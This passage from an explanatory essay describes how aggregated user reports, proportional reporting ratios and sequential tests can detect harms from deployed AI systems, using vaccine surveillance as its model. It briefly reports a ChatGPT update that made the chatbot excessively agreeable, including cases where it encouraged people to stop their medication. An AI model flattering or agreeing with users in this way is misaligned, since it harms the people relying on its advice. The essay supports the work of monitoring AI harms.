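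*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach *aggregated individual reporting*. It gives the example of an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. Users posted examples on social media, including some in which the chatbot encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that ChatGPT seemed to have caused, but OpenAI took no comparable public action. Dai and colleagues suspect that posts about the agreeableness filled so much of X's feed that everyone could see how common it was, whereas the crises appeared on Reddit as separate personal stories. The comparison is only suggestive, because the problem behind the crises was also harder to fix.

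### What the operator collects

Each system covers one product, and the operator decides in advance what pattern would lead to action. Dai and colleagues give these hypothetical examples:

| Product | Operator | Contents of a report | Pattern that triggers action | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's loan algorithm | Campaign group | Applicant's demographic details and a claim of discrimination | One group suffers disproportionate harm | Gather evidence for a lawsuit |
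| Software that writes notes on medical appointments | Hospital | Comments, the software's text and staff corrections | Repeated errors in one kind of appointment | Warn staff and the supplier |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Conversation and comments | Dangerous behaviour affecting many users | Return to the previous model |

A developer can check its own logs and change the product quickly, but it can also ignore or hide the results. An outside group can't change the product and has to rely on the press, regulators or courts. As of June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Existing incident databases mostly collect separate news events about many products.

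A channel that collects complaints also needs to analyse them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must reply. This process focuses on resolving individual cases, but academics have found worrying trends by analysing the same complaints together.

### Vaccine reports and expected numbers

Medicine has the longest experience with this approach. Two US health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Patients, relatives, doctors and manufacturers can report a health problem that follows a vaccination. The system accepts every report without judging whether the vaccine caused the problem, according to *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, a CIDRAP opinion article by the physician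 Jake Scott.

In July 1999 the CDC published 15 VAERS reports of infants who had developed a bowel obstruction after receiving RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus. Some infants develop this obstruction anyway, so the CDC needed to know how many cases to expect by chance. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and the usual rate was roughly 50 cases per 100,000 infants a year. The expected number in the week after a dose was therefore

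1,500,000 × (50 ÷ 100,000) × (7 ÷ 365) ≈ 14

VAERS had 11 cases that began within a week of a dose, fewer than expected. But doctors report only a fraction of cases. If they had reported half, the true number would have been 22. The CDC recommended postponing further doses while it investigated. Studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated infants then confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

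People who ignore the expected number can make a harmless product look deadly. In May 2021 the television host Tucker Carlson used VAERS reports to tell viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after COVID-19 vaccination, or about 30 a day. More than 140 million Americans had received a dose by then. At the country's usual death rate, about 23,000 people in a group that size die every week.

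### Proportional reporting ratios

An operator often doesn't know how many people use a product, so it can't calculate an expected number this way. VAERS has the same problem because it doesn't record how many people received each vaccine. Analysts can instead ask whether one problem makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) is

PRR = [*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)]

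where *a* is the number of reports of the problem for this product, *b* is the product's other reports, and *c* and *d* are the same two numbers for all other products. Suppose a channel has these reports about chatbots:

| | Missed a suicide risk | Any other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All other chatbots | 40 | 3,960 | 4,000 |

The problem accounts for 5% of reports about chatbot A and 1% of reports about the others, so the PRR is 5. A common rule in drug safety is to investigate if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

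The PRR doesn't measure danger directly. If chatbot A's developer fixed a billing fault that had caused 200 of the other complaints, the PRR would double to 10, even though the chatbot would be no more likely to miss a suicide risk.

The ratio can also hide a fault shared by several products. Suppose chatbots A and B use the same faulty model, and each has 1,000 reports, 50 of them about missed suicide risks. All the other chatbots together have 500 reports, five of them about this problem. Comparing A with the unaffected chatbots gives a PRR of 5. Comparing it with every other chatbot, including B, gives only 1.4, so the operator would not investigate.

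Statisticians call this *masking*, and it may have affected the monitoring of COVID-19 vaccines. The FDA's method compared each vaccine with the whole database, but reports about two similar vaccines had come to dominate it. In *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* (Tribe, 2026), the vaccinologist Helen Petousis-Harris compares this to looking for a brake defect in red cars when nearly every car in the repair shop is red. StudyFinds' *FDA Warned COVID Vaccine Safety Tool Was Broken* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by the medical journal *The BMJ*, reports that a separate CDC method flagged heart inflammation for 13 consecutive weeks in 2022, while the FDA's method flagged nothing.

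The investigation's wider significance is disputed. In *Once again, The BMJ, wittingly or unwittingly, reinforces an antivax narrative*, Gorski (2026) accuses the journal of amplifying an old anti-vaccine story. Petousis-Harris thinks the investigation raises legitimate concerns, but notes that other analyses had identified the heart inflammation in 2021. An AI channel should therefore use more than one comparison group, especially since many AI products run on the same few models. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* required four formulas to agree. This reduces false alarms, but doesn't prevent masking if all the formulas use the same comparison group.

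### A test that runs as reports arrive

An operator may also want to know whether a product harms some groups more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of the reports with a reference rate, the group's share of the product's users. The operator chooses how far a group's share of the reports must exceed that rate to justify an inquiry.

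Their best-performing version works like a series of bets. Suppose young men make up 10% of vaccinated people, and the operator wants to know whether they account for more than 20% of the reports about a heart problem, twice their share of the vaccinated. The test starts with an imaginary $1. At one possible stake, the money grows by 40% each time a report concerns a young man and shrinks by 10% each time it doesn't. If young men account for exactly 20% of reports, the gains and losses balance on average. If they account for half, the money reaches $290 after about 49 reports.

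With fair bets, the chance of ever turning $1 into $290 is at most 1 in 290. An operator testing 29 groups can therefore investigate any group that reaches $290 and keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 10%, even if it checks the results after every new report. With 7,000 groups, the target would rise to $70,000, but the number of reports needed in this example would rise only to about 97.

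Dai and colleagues ran the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. These dates somewhat overstate how quickly the test works because the researchers already knew which condition to examine. They also had to use separate figures for age and sex to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated.

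A second trial used simulated complaints from people whom three large US lenders had refused a mortgage. The aim was to find groups in which the lenders refused unusually many people with healthy finances. When financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain, the test needed 638 complaints on average to flag a group, and that group's real risk was 1.70 times the average. When the applicants with the weakest finances were the most likely to complain, it needed 403, and the group's risk was 1.65 times the average. The test therefore worked even with many unfounded complaints, and nobody had to decide who was sincere. It would work less well if the unfounded complaints came mostly from one group.

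### When the harm falls on a small group

Suppose the chatbot that misreads an idiom has 10 million users, and 20,000 of them speak the idiom's language. In a year, it gives dangerous advice to 2% of those speakers and 0.1% of everyone else. The overall rate is 0.104%, so anyone watching only that figure would hardly notice that one group faces 20 times the risk.

The group is much easier to see in the reports. If 5% of the people harmed file a report, and nobody files by mistake, speakers of the language send 20 of the 519 reports, or 3.9%, although they are only 0.2% of users. The table shows what happens if they report less often than other people. The last column gives the shortest likely wait before the betting test flags them, assuming the operator tests 29 groups and looks for those with more than twice their expected share of reports.

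| Share of harmed speakers who report | Their reports in a year | Other people's reports | Reports compared with share of users | Wait for a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, like everyone else | 20 | 499 | 19 times | 6 months |
| 1% | 4 | 499 | 4 times | 7 years |
| 0.25% | 1 | 499 | Equal | Never |

Fear, a form in an unfamiliar language or an earlier false rejection could each reduce the group's reporting this much. A flag is still informative when a group under-reports, because the group's true risk is higher than its reports suggest. But an operator can't treat the lack of a flag as evidence of safety.

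Over-reporting has the opposite effect. Dai and colleagues show that if a group has at least β times its expected share of reports, and its members report harm at most *b* times as readily as the average person, its true risk is at least β ÷ *b* times the average. For example, if a group has 1.75 times its expected share and might over-report by up to 25%, its risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

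The operator also needs to know how many users belong to each group, though a rough figure is enough when the difference is large. If speakers of the language made up anywhere from 0.1% to 0.5% of users, 3.9% of reports would still be 8 to 39 times their share of users. Somebody also has to include the language in the list of groups and ask about it on the form, which is a harder problem. If two groups have the same relative risk, the test will flag the larger one sooner.

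### Floods and copied reports

This approach tolerates scattered mistakes but is vulnerable to coordinated reporting. Suppose chatbot A had only four reports of missed suicide risks out of 400, the same 1% share as its competitors. A rival could raise the PRR from 1 to 2.5 with six false reports, which would cost $300 at $50 per account. Chatbot A's developer could also hide a real problem. If 20 of the 400 reports concerned missed suicide risks, the developer could bring the PRR below 2 by filing just over 600 trivial complaints about its own product. The sender of 400 machine-written reports might partly hide the problem by accident, since the PRR would fall from 5 to 2.5 if they all described other problems with chatbot A.

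Similarity clustering helps staff find such floods. Software converts each report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups reports whose numbers are close together. Anthropic's Clio system groups conversations with Claude in a similar way. But staff shouldn't delete reports just because they resemble each other, since honest people who experience the same failure will also describe it in similar terms.

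It would be better to keep the whole cluster and count its independent sources. Reports from one account should count as one source, and reports that copy the same viral post should count for less than separate first-hand accounts. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ]

Here *n* is the number of reports and ρ (rho) measures how much they depend on one another, from 0 for independent reports to 1 for copies. Fifty reports count as about two independent ones if ρ is 0.5, and about eight if ρ is 0.1. Staff would have to estimate ρ from accounts, timing and wording, and a patient attacker could vary all three. A successful attack, though, would lead to an unnecessary investigation, not an automatic penalty for the company.

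### Publicity and payment

News coverage also changes who reports. The biostatistician Jeffrey Morris told Undark (2025) that people reported virtually every kind of event to VAERS far more often in 2021 than before, including sunburn and broken bones. A general increase like this distorts the PRR fairly little, because the PRR compares shares, but publicity about one problem distorts it badly. If a news story tripled chatbot A's reports of missed suicide risks from four to 12, its PRR would rise from 1 to 2.9 even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

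Staff could check whether the increase also appears in reports of events that predate the story and left a dated record. They shouldn't discard the later reports, because a story may help genuine victims realise that an AI system was involved.

Paying for reports could distort the numbers in a similar way. In October 2026 the US health department announced a plan to pay doctors for reporting suspected vaccine injuries (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). CIDRAP's article objects that this would increase recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rose. The plan might also reduce under-reporting, because busy doctors have little time for the form. But it would pay for any suspicion, and a similar incentive attracted many false reports in the Hamburg experiment.

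### When one report has to be enough

Pattern detection is useless for the engineer's report because nobody else is reporting the dangerous test result, and waiting for a pattern could mean waiting for several disasters. Even if staff thought the report had only a 1% chance of being true, reading it would be worth $100,000 if an investigation could prevent $10 million of harm. Staff shouldn't wait for a second report before checking the rival's demonstration either, because they can reproduce the flaw immediately.

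VAERS combines both methods. According to *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination*, experts review every report of a serious event individually and investigate further when needed. But in 2023 an investigation by *The BMJ* found that VAERS was failing to meet its own standards, according to BMJ Group's *Investigation raises concerns that the system is not operating as intended*. Accepting every report doesn't help the people who send them unless there are enough staff to follow up the serious ones.

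An AI channel therefore needs a separate urgent route for risks to life, large-scale security flaws and similar dangers. At two minutes each to check whether the claim would be serious if true, the mass sender's 400 reports would take staff about 13 hours. Limiting each account to one open urgent report would cut that to a few minutes without delaying the engineer.

### Auditing the reports that nobody read

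If staff investigate only patterns and urgent claims, most other reports will go unread. Staff can audit a random sample of these, as they would with rejected reports. As a rule of thumb, if they read *n* reports and find nothing important, the true rate of important reports could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Reading 150 reports would take 50 hours. If none of them mattered, up to about 2% of the rest still might, or about 200 out of 10,000.

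Staff can do better by concentrating on the reports where they are most likely to miss something. Suppose 60 of the 10,000 unread reports are in languages that no staff member understands. A random sample of 150 would probably include only one of them. Reading all 60 with help from people who speak those languages would take about 20 hours, and might turn up the report about the idiom in the years before a statistical test could flag it.

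Dai and colleagues also suggest verifying some reports to learn how people use the channel. Suppose checks confirmed 80% of the reports that other chatbots had missed a suicide risk, but only 20% of those about chatbot A. Counting only confirmed reports would reduce chatbot A's PRR from 5 to about 1.3. Before making that correction, staff would need to check that chatbot A's failures weren't just harder to reproduce.

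### Accepting a report without publishing it

VAERS makes its unverified reports public, so anyone can misuse them. One study used the database to link vaccines to sudden infant death, partly because reported deaths clustered in the days after vaccination. But people are more likely to report a death that happens the next day than one that happens a month later, so the reports would cluster even if vaccines were harmless. The journal retracted the study, and in June 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., demanded an explanation, according to Techdirt.

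A channel can avoid much of this by accepting every report but publishing only what it has checked. However, outside researchers can't use reports that are kept secret, and a developer running its own channel could hide an embarrassing pattern. Dai and colleagues could test their method on myocarditis because VAERS reports were public. An independent operator could publish each pattern that triggers an inquiry, with the number of independent sources, the comparison group and the result. It could also let approved researchers examine the underlying reports with names removed.

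Even totals can reveal too much about small groups. If the operator published that one user of a language with 40,000 speakers had reported a suicide-related failure, her neighbours might guess who she was. The operator could combine several small languages in the public figures and give the exact language only to the people fixing the chatbot.
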